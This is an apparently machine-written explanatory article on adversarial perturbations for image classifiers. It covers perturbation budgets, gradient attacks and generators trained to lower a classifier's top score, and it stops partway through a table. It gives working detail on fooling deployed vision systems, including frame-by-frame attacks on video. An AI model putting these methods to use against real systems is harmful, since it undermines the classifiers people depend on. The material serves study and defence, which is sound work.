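# Learned adversarial perturbations that lower an image classifier's top score without visible change

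## What is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to change the model's answer. For an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, the perturbation is a slight shift in pixel values. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), VGG-19, a widely used classifier, recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. It misclassifies the bird after each pixel value is changed by at most 4/255 of the full range, too little for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, a term that goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

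Early methods computed perturbations one image at a time. A second neural network, called a perturbation generator, can also learn to produce perturbations, and after training it makes each one in a single pass. It can learn to lower the score of whichever class the classifier ranked first without visibly changing the image.

### From pixels to a ranking of classes

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In an 8-bit image, each is a whole number from 0 to 255, though many programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a list of equally many numbers, which the attacker adds to the image's numbers one by one.

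The classifier is a function that turns these 150,528 numbers into 1,000 others, one per class. Training on labelled photographs has fixed its internal weights, and an attacker leaves them alone. The raw scores that come out are logits. They may be positive or negative and have no natural unit, so a further step, the softmax function, converts them into values that behave like probabilities. For logits z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class i is

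pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the label C(x) of an image x as the class with the largest pᵢ. Because the exponential function is always increasing, the classes rank in the same order by logit as by probability.

A perturbation can lower the top score without changing the label. Take a made-up classifier with three classes, whose logits for an image are 5 for robin, 3 for finch and 1 for lamp. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a perturbation lowers the robin logit to 3.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become 59.2%, 35.9% and 4.9%, and the label is still robin. The finch probability triples even though its logit stays the same, because the probabilities must add up to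 100%. The label changes only when the robin logit drops below 3. At 2.5, for example, finch leads with 57.4%.

### The perturbation budget

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that C(x + δ) differs from C(x) and the size of δ is at most ε. Without this limit the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a robin with a picture of a lamp. The sum x + δ must also be a valid image, so attack programs clip any value outside the range from 0 to 255.

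Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, which reduces a long list of changes to one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 110 and 130, and all 150,528 values may change at once. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much.

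The figure of 10 comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), who set the budget at 10 for L∞ and 2,000 for L2. An average image in their validation set has an L∞ norm of about 250 and an L2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget is roughly 4% of the corresponding norm. They judged perturbations of that size "quasi-imperceptible". Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) adopted both budgets when they trained generators in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*.

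The two limits allow different perturbations. Changing every value by 10, the most the L∞ limit allows, gives an L2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the L2 limit. But the L2 limit would let an attacker change a hundred values by 200 each, which is a visible blot. The choice of norm also affects the trained patterns. Under the L2 limit, one of the patterns that Poursaeed and colleagues trained had something like a bird in its top left corner, while under the L∞ limit the perturbation spread over the whole picture.

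Budgets also vary between studies, which makes success rates hard to compare. The robin example used 4/255, while the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allows 16/255. A small norm also doesn't guarantee that people won't see the change. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance of this kind perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they use the norms because earlier work did.

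### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any other class. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one chosen label, such as "ostrich". An attack that only lowers the top score is untargeted, because it does not specify which class should replace the top one. A perturbation can also be image-dependent, meaning it is made for a particular image, or universal, meaning the same pattern is intended to work on most images.

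In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can see the classifier's scores, only its final label, or nothing. In the last case, the attacker builds the perturbation on a different classifier, to which they have full access, and hopes that it also works on the first. This is called transfer. The classifier used to build the perturbation is the source classifier ("surrogate" in much of the literature), and the one whose prediction the attacker wants to change is the attacked classifier (often "victim" or, confusingly, "target").

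The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly, compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the original predictions. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack that counts any wrong label as a success needs no change on the other 20%. For that classifier, a perturbation that changes no predictions would have a fooling rate of 0%, while the error rate would still be 20%. A perturbation that turns a wrong label into the right one raises both the fooling rate and the accuracy.

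Poursaeed and colleagues treat the two measures as highly correlated, which is reasonable for an accurate classifier. Wang and colleagues report an "attack success rate" based on comparing predictions with the true label, so their percentages are not exactly fooling rates. The fooling rate is better suited to an attack on the classifier's top class, whether or not that class is correct, but it does not show how far the top score fell or which class replaced the original one.

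### Following the gradient

Random noise is a poor way to find such a perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 lowered accuracy to 0%. The effect depends on the direction of the change, which can be found from the gradient.

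The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Each one tells how fast the score rises as the corresponding pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how a network's error depends on its weights during training, yields this list as well if one carries it through to the input and holds the weights fixed. Write g for the gradient of the top logit z. For a small perturbation,

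z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker makes the sum as negative as an L∞ budget permits by lowering each value by ε where the gradient is positive and raising it by ε where the gradient is negative. Under this approximation, the logit falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose that changing one value by one grey level moves the logit by only 0.00001 on average. Changing a single value by 10 then lowers the logit by 0.0001, but changing all 150,528 values by 10, each in the direction that lowers the logit, lowers it by about 15. The approximation is good only close to the original image, so the true fall may be quite different, but the example shows how tiny changes to many values can add up to a large effect.

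Most per-image attacks use this gradient. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for that label (loss is the error measure that training reduces), and searched for the weighting that was just enough to produce the label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with one step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss for the correct label and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. This fast gradient sign method is quick but crude. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a method that looks for the smallest change instead. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary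 between two labels, and repeats until the label flips. On the GoogLeNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger optimisation attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. These attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

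Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one large one. After each step it projects the result back into the budget, which for L∞ means clipping every value to within ε of the original. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one step fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps within the same budget fooled it on 99.6%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the method from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used the method for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on perturbed images so that it keeps its answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes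 projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

### Optimising a perturbation or learning one

These attacks need access to the classifier and must compute fresh gradients for each new image. A generator moves that work to a training stage. Let G be a network that takes an image x and returns a perturbation G(x). During training, the attacker adds G(x) to x, feeds the sum to the attacked classifier, measures how well the perturbation worked, and backpropagates through the classifier to update the weights of G. The classifier stays fixed. Training finds one set of weights that works well on average over thousands of images, instead of a separate δ for each image. Afterwards, the attacker no longer needs the classifier and can compute a perturbation for a new image with one forward pass through G. If G takes random noise instead of an image, its output can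 serve as a universal perturbation, which is computed once and reused across images.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, timed three methods on 1,000 adversarial examples:

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Attacked classifier needed for each new image? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation of each image | more than 3 hours | yes |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.06 seconds | yes |
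| Trained generator | less than 0.01 seconds | no |

The generator's time excludes its training, so the time saved depends on how many images the attacker wants to perturb. The comparison with three hours also somewhat overstates the generator's advantage, since the slow methods look for an especially small change to each picture, and the fast gradient sign method was already quick enough for most purposes. The more important difference is that the attacker needs access to the inside of the classifier only while training the generator, an arrangement Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox".

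One disadvantage of a learned generator is that it uses the same weights for every image and makes only one attempt at each, while a per-image attack can keep working on a difficult image until the label changes. So the generator's success on a new image depends on regularities it picked up from the training images. Its behaviour also depends on what training rewarded, and a loss that rewards only a lower top score does not determine which class replaces the old one. An account of these generators therefore needs to cover how they are trained, where the predictions go once the old class loses its lead, and what "looks the same" guarantees about a picture.

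## How is a network trained to produce perturbations?

A perturbation generator learns like most neural networks, through many small corrections to its weights. The attacker passes each output through the attacked classifier and uses the resulting scores to measure how well the perturbation worked, so the generator doesn't need examples of good perturbations to imitate.

### The training loop

Training processes images in small batches, typically of 32 to 128. For each batch, the program runs the clean images through the classifier and records each image's top class as its old label. It then gives the generator either the image itself, for an image-dependent perturbation, or random noise, for a universal one. The generator returns a grid of numbers the size of the image. The program bounds these numbers to fit the budget ε, adds them to the image and clips the sum to valid pixel values. The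 classifier scores the altered image, and a loss function turns the scores into one number, the loss, that is low when the old label has a low probability. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the generator's weights, and the program shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

```
freeze all weights of the classifier f
set the weights θ of the generator G to random values

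for each batch of images x, until results stop improving:
    c    = top class of f(x)             # old label
    u    = x, or random noise            # image-dependent, or universal
    δ    = bound(G(u), ε)                # respect the budget
    x̂    = clip(x + δ, 0, 255)           # keep a valid image
    L    = fooling_loss(f(x̂), c)         # low when class c scores low
    θ    = θ − step · (gradient of L with respect to θ)
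```

The last line relies on the chain rule of calculus, which splits the gradient into a product:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x̂ · ∂x̂/∂δ · ∂δ/∂θ.

The factor ∂L/∂x̂ contains the pixel gradients, which per-image attacks use to change the pixels directly and which are used here to update the generator. The factor ∂x̂/∂δ is 1 where a pixel value stayed within the valid range and 0 where it was clipped. The factor ∂δ/∂θ depends on the generator's layers and on the bounding step.

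Suppose that raising the blue value of one pixel in a photograph of a robin raises the loss. The update then changes the weights to lower the generator's output for that value. But the same weights produce the rest of the perturbation and the perturbations for all other images, so each update is a compromise across the batch.

The classifier's weights have to stay fixed. If the program updated them too, it could lower the loss by ruining the classifier, and the resulting perturbations would be of little use against the original.

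Clipping cannot push a perturbation over budget, since it only moves values back towards the original, but it can weaken the perturbation. In an overexposed sky, for example, many values are already 255, so clipping removes any increase, and the values it clips contribute no gradient.

### Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, say they were one of three groups that posted generators of this kind within about four days in December 2017. All three groups tested on convolutional classifiers (networks that scan an image with small learned filters) from 2012 to 2016. Their success rates therefore describe older classifiers, and current ones may respond quite differently.

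Poursaeed and colleagues, who were first by twelve hours, took their generators from networks that translate one image into another, and tried two architectures. A U-Net shrinks its input step by step to a small grid and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A ResNet generator also shrinks and enlarges its input, with a series of "residual blocks" in between, each of which adds a correction to its own input. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, though the group used the U-Net for universal perturbations under the L2 limit.

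For the universal version, they draw one image-sized grid of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep it fixed. The generator turns this grid into a pattern, and the program adds the same pattern to every training image. For the image-dependent version, the generator's input is the image to be perturbed. In both cases the program multiplies the raw output G(u) by

min(1, ε / ‖G(u)‖),

where ‖G(u)‖ is the norm of the output. If the norm is 40 and the limit is 10, the factor is 0.25 and the whole pattern shrinks to a quarter of its strength. If the norm is 8, the factor is 1 and the pattern stays as it is.

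The method to beat was the iterative one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which also produces universal perturbations. It goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, it computes a small extra change that does, adds this to the pattern and brings the result back within the budget. Both groups measured fooling rates on ImageNet's validation images:

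| Budget | Attacked classifier | Trained generator | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| L∞ = 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L∞ = 10 | Inception | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2 = 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |

The generator beats the iterative method in five rows, but the Inception row compares different classifiers. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, while the iterative result is for the older Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet). Of the other rows, the generator wins four and loses one, by nine points on ResNet-152. Poursaeed and colleagues do not explain this loss.

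The image-dependent generator gave these fooling rates at three L∞ limits:

| Attacked classifier | L∞ = 7 | L∞ = 10 | L∞ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

At a limit of 10, access to the image helped a great deal on Inception-v3, where the universal pattern had reached 82.7%. It did not help on VGG-16, where the image-dependent generator reached 80.8% and the universal pattern 83.7%. In principle, an image-dependent generator should never do worse, because it could ignore its input and always output the universal pattern. The shortfall must come from training, which found a worse solution than the universal pattern. Poursaeed and colleagues note that the image-dependent generator converged to simple patterns that change the prediction for most images, though the patterns also contained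 features of the particular image.

The same architecture can also produce perturbations that make the classifier output a chosen label. Averaged over ten randomly picked targets, the universal version made Inception-v3 output the chosen label for 52.0% of images at L∞ = 10, and the image-dependent version did so for 89.1%. Adapting the perturbation to each image made a large difference here, as one would expect, because the universal version has to produce the same label for every kind of image with a single pattern.

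Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that an untargeted generator with six residual blocks took 0.27 milliseconds per image on a Titan Xp graphics card and 4.7 milliseconds on a Tesla K40, with the network split across two cards. At that speed, an attacker could perturb live video frame by frame.

They also tested whether blurring the image removes the effect. With a Gaussian blur of width 1.25, the classifier recovered on 8.0% of the generator's images, against 23.0% for an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. At a width of 0.75, the two were about equal, at 0.8% and 0.5%. The test used an L∞ limit of 16, which is looser than in their other classification results.

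### NAG and its diversity term

Training a generator with a fixed input is an indirect way to find a single pattern. In *NAG* ("Network for Adversary Generation"), Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) set out to train a generator that produces a different effective pattern for each random input.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two networks improve by competing. Mopuri and colleagues started from this design, but it needs real examples, and no collection of effective perturbations existed. They therefore replaced the discriminator with the frozen classifier. The classifier can test any candidate perturbation, so the generator needs no examples, and training is simpler because only the generator changes.

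The generator's input is a list of ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Lists of 50 or 100 numbers gave similar fooling rates, but the patterns looked less varied. The main text describes a generator with five deconvolution layers, which enlarge a small grid to the size of the image, but the appendix lists seven, preceded by a fully connected layer. The tanh function squeezes each output value into the range from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies the result by 10, so no pixel value can change by more than 10.

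Training used 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class, and levelled off after 60 to 70 passes through them. It needs no human labels, because the old label is the classifier's own prediction for the clean image. The fooling rate rose with the number of training images. For generators trained against ResNet-152, it was 61.5% with 1,000 images, 78.2% with 4,000, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. Hayes and Danezis found something similar on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, where the success rate was 17.1% with 50 training images and 80.2% with 10,000.

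A loss that only lowers the old label's probability doesn't reward the generator for using its random input. If one pattern fools the classifier on most images, the generator can output that pattern for every input and still achieve a low loss. Mopuri and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in iterative methods, which produce nearly the same perturbation on every run, even with a different starting point or image order.

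Their remedy is to add a second term, called the diversity term, to the loss. With a batch of 32 images and 32 perturbations, for example, the program adds one perturbation to each image and runs the results through the classifier. It then shuffles the perturbations so that every image gets a different one, and runs the classifier again. This gives two lists of class probabilities for each image. Since the image is the same both times, any difference between the lists comes from the perturbations. The diversity term measures this difference as a cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists, and training increases it.

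Two patterns thus count as different when they lead the classifier to different probabilities, even if they look alike. Mopuri and colleagues also tried comparing the classifier's internal features at two earlier layers. On the classifier VGG-F, the average fooling rate was between 93.6% and 94.8% for all three choices, and they kept the final probabilities because that choice produced the most varied-looking patterns.

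Increasing the weight on the diversity term spread the predictions over more labels but lowered the fooling rate. With ResNet-50 as the attacked classifier, generators were trained at three weights, and diversity was measured by how many new labels it took to cover 95% of the predictions. At a weight of 0.1, the fooling rate was 89.0% and the label count was 253. At a weight of 1, the value used elsewhere, the figures were 86.6% and 315, and at 10 they were 76.3% and 348. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes the term as a way to increase the fooling rate, but these results suggest the opposite for the attacked classifier. No generator was trained with a weight of zero, so the experiment does not show whether the generator would have collapsed onto one pattern without the term.

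Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator against each of seven classifiers and tested its perturbations on all seven. In the table, each row is the classifier a generator was trained against, and each column is the classifier attacked. The values are average fooling rates in per cent at L∞ = 10, rounded to one decimal place, with the iterative method's rates in brackets where they exist.

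| Source | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1 (93.7) | 81.3 (71.8) | 64.2 (48.4) | 52.9 (42.1) | 55.4 (42.1) | 50.6 | 47.7 (47.4) |
| CaffeNet | 79.3 (74.0) | 96.4 (93.3) | 66.7 (47.7) | 50.4 (39.9) | 55.1 (39.9) | 52.4 | 48.6 (48.0) |
| GoogLeNet | 64.8 (46.2) | 70.5 (43.8) | 90.4 (78.9) | 56.4 (39.2) | 59.1 (39.8) | 63.2 | 59.2 (45.5) |
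| VGG-16 | 60.6 (63.4) | 65.6 (55.8) | 67.4 (56.5) | 77.6 (78.3) | 73.3 (73.1) | 61.3 | 54.4 (63.4) |
| VGG-19 | 67.8 (64.0) | 67.6 (57.2) | 74.5 (53.6) | 80.6 (73.5) | 83.8 (77.8) | 68.8 | 65.4 (58.0) |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 63.4 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 57.7 (46.3) | 64.9 (46.3) | 62.3 (50.5) | 52.2 (47.0) | 53.2 (45.5) | 73.3 | 87.2 (84.0) |

The white-box results on the diagonal are averages over 100 perturbations from each generator, and the other cells are averages over ten. Results can vary a good deal between perturbations from the same generator. The standard deviation is mostly between one and five points, but reaches 8.5 points for perturbations trained on VGG-F and tested on VGG-16.

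Across the 36 pairs with figures for both methods, the generator averages 66.9% and the iterative method 57.7%. The generator leads by an average of about four points on the classifier used for training and about ten points on the others. The iterative method scores higher in only three pairs, all with VGG-16 as the source.

The generator trained on VGG-16 fools that classifier on 77.6% of images, while perturbations trained on VGG-19 fool VGG-16 on 80.6%. A universal perturbation of this size can therefore fool VGG-16 on more than 77.6% of images. As with the image-dependent generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, a published fooling rate is the result of one training run, and the classifier may well be easier to fool than the rate suggests.

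### Universal adversarial networks

Hayes and Danezis call their version a universal adversarial network. It uses five deconvolution layers and three fully connected layers to turn 100 random numbers into a perturbation. Its loss compares the score of the originally predicted class with the highest score among the other classes, and has no diversity term.

The network was trained on 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and tested on the remaining 10,000. Without any perturbation, VGG-19 has an error rate of 29% on these images. Under an L∞ limit equivalent to 10, the network's perturbations raised the error rate to 84.6% on VGG-19, 88.1% on ResNet-152 and 77.1% on Inception-v3. The iterative method reached 82.3%, 87.9% and 73.8% on the same classifiers.

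Hayes and Danezis write that they consistently outperform earlier methods. Their results under L∞ support this on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but under L2 the iterative method did slightly better on unseen images in four of six tests. Poursaeed and colleagues also recorded a loss under L2, on ResNet-152, so the advantage of a generator looks less dependable for that norm.

Their experiments also show that some variety can arise without a diversity term, though such a term seems to widen the range of patterns. During training they repeatedly compared the patterns produced from two different random inputs. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, never rose above 0.8, and the pixel differences kept growing. The generator therefore did not collapse onto a single pattern, although its patterns shared much of their structure. This variety barely affected the attack's success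 on CIFAR-10, where error rates with varying noise were within one percentage point of those with a single fixed input.

Hayes and Danezis also tried to reproduce NAG, but they could not obtain its source code and did not succeed, although the NAG paper gives an address for the code. They instead compared published numbers, which meant comparing their own error rates with the other groups' fooling rates. On VGG-19 the figures are 84.6% for their network, 83.8% for NAG and 80.1% for Poursaeed and colleagues. Differences of this size mean little because the measures are not the same.

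### Keeping the change small

A hard bound keeps the perturbation within the budget whatever the generator outputs, and there are several ways to impose one. Suppose most values in a raw output are near 5, a single value is 50, and the limit is 10. The L∞ scaling used by Poursaeed and colleagues multiplies every value by 0.2, so the outlier becomes 10 and the others shrink to about 1, which leaves most of the budget unused. Simple clipping would cut the outlier to 10 and leave the rest near 5. The tanh function in NAG also acts on each value separately, but it flattens out near the limit, so values close to ±10 hardly respond to further training. Under L∞ scaling, the generator does best if it avoids outliers, which fits the evenly spread patterns that Poursaeed and colleagues obtained with that norm.

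A hard bound penalizes a change of 10 grey levels no more than a change of 2, as long as both are within the limit. Larger changes usually fool the classifier on more images, so trained perturbations tend to reach the limit. The bound also applies equally across the picture, so a change of 10 grey levels counts the same in a smooth sky as in long grass.

A distance penalty adds the size of the perturbation, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss. This favours small changes even when a fixed limit would allow larger ones, but the penalty alone sets no maximum. The network can still learn to produce a large perturbation if the gain in fooling the classifier outweighs the penalty, and because the loss is averaged over many images, it can stay low even when a few perturbations are large. Poursaeed and colleagues make this objection to Adversarial Transformation Networks, an earlier generator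 without a fixed bound, and say its perturbations might be detectable.

Hayes and Danezis combine a penalty on perturbation size with a hard limit. The penalty discourages perturbations larger than necessary, and the limit holds even if the penalty is too weak. They first scale each perturbation to about a tenth of the limit, then raise the scale whenever the loss stops falling, up to the full limit.

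Xiao and colleagues use a discriminator in the design they call AdvGAN. Here the classifier does not take the discriminator's place, as it does in NAG, and the generator has to satisfy both networks. The discriminator learns to tell perturbed images from real ones, while the generator learns to make that difficult and to fool the classifier at the same time. The complete loss is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge,

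where L_adv measures the failure to fool the classifier, L_GAN is low when the discriminator cannot tell the perturbed images apart, and α and β are weights. The last term is a penalty that applies only above a threshold c: it is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). A perturbation with an L2 norm below c costs nothing, so the term works like a soft version of a hard bound.

The discriminator can detect flaws that no norm measures, such as a regular grid of dots that never occurs in photographs. But it only scores how much a picture resembles real pictures in general. A convincing photograph of a slightly different robin would also score well, so another constraint has to keep the result close to the original image. The discriminator is also a neural network with its own weaknesses, and the generator may learn to exploit them with pictures that don't look natural to people.

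On MNIST, with the same L∞ limit of 0.3 throughout, Xiao and colleagues got a success rate of 98.3% with the complete loss. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a plain L2 penalty in place of the other two terms. It is surprising that the discriminator helped, since it places an extra demand on the generator, and a demand for realism does not by itself create new ways to fool a classifier. One possible reason is that it made training easier. Poursaeed and colleagues, however, got worse results when they added a discriminator to their fooling loss. They used ImageNet photographs rather than handwritten digits, so the two findings do not settle whether discriminators help in general.

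Xiao and colleagues still applied an L∞ bound in their tests, so their results don't show that a discriminator alone can keep perturbations small. In their trial on ImageNet-style pictures, the bound was 0.01, which is about 2.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack made the classifier assign the chosen label to every image, but the trial used only 100 images and one classifier, Inception-v3.

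### Dropping the generator

A universal perturbation for ImageNet consists of 150,528 numbers. The last layer of Hayes and Danezis's generator alone has 1,024 × 150,528 weights, or about 154 million, which raises the question of why one would train a generator instead of adjusting the 150,528 numbers directly.

Later work removed the generator from the training loop and optimized a single pattern δ directly. The program adds δ to a batch of images, computes the average loss, uses the gradient to update δ, and then clips δ to the budget. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this method. Before each update of δ, it briefly retrains a copy of the classifier to be more certain of the old labels, then adjusts the images to the same end. The pattern has to overcome both changes. Both adjustments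 start small and grow during training, and every batch starts again from the original classifier.

At a budget of 10/255, the pattern made by Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 98.4% of images, compared with 83.7% for the generator by Poursaeed and colleagues and 77.6% for NAG. On VGG-19 it reached 97.8%, compared with 80.1% for Poursaeed and colleagues and 83.8% for NAG. Its lead over NAG was smaller on GoogLeNet, at 93.3% to 90.4%. Across five classifiers, it averaged 95.9% and NAG averaged 87.1%. Zhang and colleagues also give an average of 82.2% for Poursaeed and colleagues, but that covers only three classifiers, and the value listed under GoogLeNet is actually for Inception-v3. The classifiers are as old as those in the 2017 experiments, so the improvement came from the attack alone, which confirms that the early generators had left much of these classifiers' weakness unexploited.

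But direct optimisation yields only one pattern per run. A generator like NAG can produce as many as the attacker wants, and an image-dependent generator can fit its perturbation to a picture it has never processed. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed generators as one of six families of transfer attack. Their benchmark includes four vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. None of the three groups from 2017 tested a generator on a vision transformer.

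## What does lowering the top score do to the other scores?

When the top class loses probability, the other classes gain the same amount in total. Which class gains most depends on how the perturbation changes the logits, which depends partly on the loss used to train the generator. Most of these losses specify only the original label, but their gradients still favour some replacement classes over others.

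In this section, c is the old label, q_c is its probability on the perturbed image, and q_j is the probability of another class j on that image. The matching logits are z_c and z_j, and all logarithms are natural.

### The losses

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one image is −log q_c, where q_c is the probability of the correct label. The simplest attack reverses the sign, so training lowers log q_c. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, trained a generator with this reversed cross-entropy and a second term for the classifier's first layer. Mopuri and colleagues chose −log(1 − q_c) for NAG. They reasoned that a label flips when its confidence falls and another's rises, but their formula doesn't specify which label should replace it. Poursaeed and colleagues used −log H, where H is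 the cross-entropy −log q_c.

Two other losses involve a second class. The logit margin, which goes back to Carlini and Wagner, is

max(z_c − z_r, −m),

where r is the highest-ranked class other than c, and m is the lead that the attacker wants r to have. Hayes and Danezis wrote their loss with log-probabilities instead of logits, but the result is the same. The softmax denominator cancels, so log q_c − log q_r = z_c − z_r.

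The least-likely loss is −log q_ℓ, where ℓ is the class the classifier ranked last on the clean image. This is ordinary cross-entropy with ℓ as the target label. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried this loss, again taking its logarithm.

### One direction, three strengths

The losses log q_c, −log(1 − q_c) and −log H depend on the logits only through q_c. The softmax function gives

∂q_c/∂z_c = q_c(1 − q_c) and ∂q_c/∂z_j = −q_c q_j.

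For any loss L that is a function of q_c alone, with slope L′, the chain rule then gives

∂L/∂z_c = s and ∂L/∂z_j = −s · q_j/(1 − q_c), where s = L′ · q_c(1 − q_c).

Training moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes the old label's logit down with strength s and every other logit up with a share q_j/(1 − q_c) of the same strength. The shares add up to 1, so the upward pushes together equal the downward push. Only s differs between the three losses:

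| Loss | Slope L′ | Strength s |
|---|---|---|
| log q_c | 1/q_c | 1 − q_c |
| −log(1 − q_c) | 1/(1 − q_c) | q_c |
| −log H | 1/(q_c H) | (1 − q_c)/H |

A made-up classifier with five classes shows how unequal the shares can be. The old label is tabby cat.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Share of the upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | 8 | 86.6% | none (pushed down) |
| tiger cat | 6 | 11.7% | 87.5% |
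| lynx | 4 | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| sofa | 1 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| fire truck | −2 | 0.004% | 0.03% |

Raising the tiger cat logit from 6 to 6.01 lowers log q_c by 0.00118, which closely matches the gradient formula's prediction of 0.01 × 0.117 = 0.00117.

Suppose the attacker could change the logits directly, subtracting 1 from tabby cat and adding a total of 1 to the other classes, divided according to their shares. Tabby cat would fall to 7 and tiger cat would rise to 6.88, giving them probabilities of 51.5% and 45.5%. Tiger cat's share of the next push would rise from 87.5% to 93.8%. The runner-up's advantage grows with each step, although the loss does not single out the runner-up.

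This also explains why using the true label as c can be risky. Mopuri and colleagues use the classifier's own prediction, while Hashemi and colleagues and Poursaeed and colleagues write their losses with the true label. If the classifier already mistakes a tabby cat for a tiger cat, lowering the "tabby cat" score mostly raises the "tiger cat" score. This strengthens the wrong prediction and doesn't increase the fooling rate.

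Measurements on real classifiers fit the idea that when one logit falls, others rise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, added up the 1,000 logits that ResNet-50 gives an image. The sum averaged 0.01, while the absolute values added up to about 1,830. The sum stayed near zero on perturbed images too. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suspect that the near-zero sum comes from training with cross-entropy, whose logit gradient always sums to zero. If the sum is fixed and the top logit falls by 5, the other 999 must rise by a total of 5, though not in any particular proportion.

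### When the push fades

The three strengths behave very differently as the old label loses probability:

| Old label's probability q_c | log q_c | −log(1 − q_c) | −log H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.866 | 0.931 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.215 |

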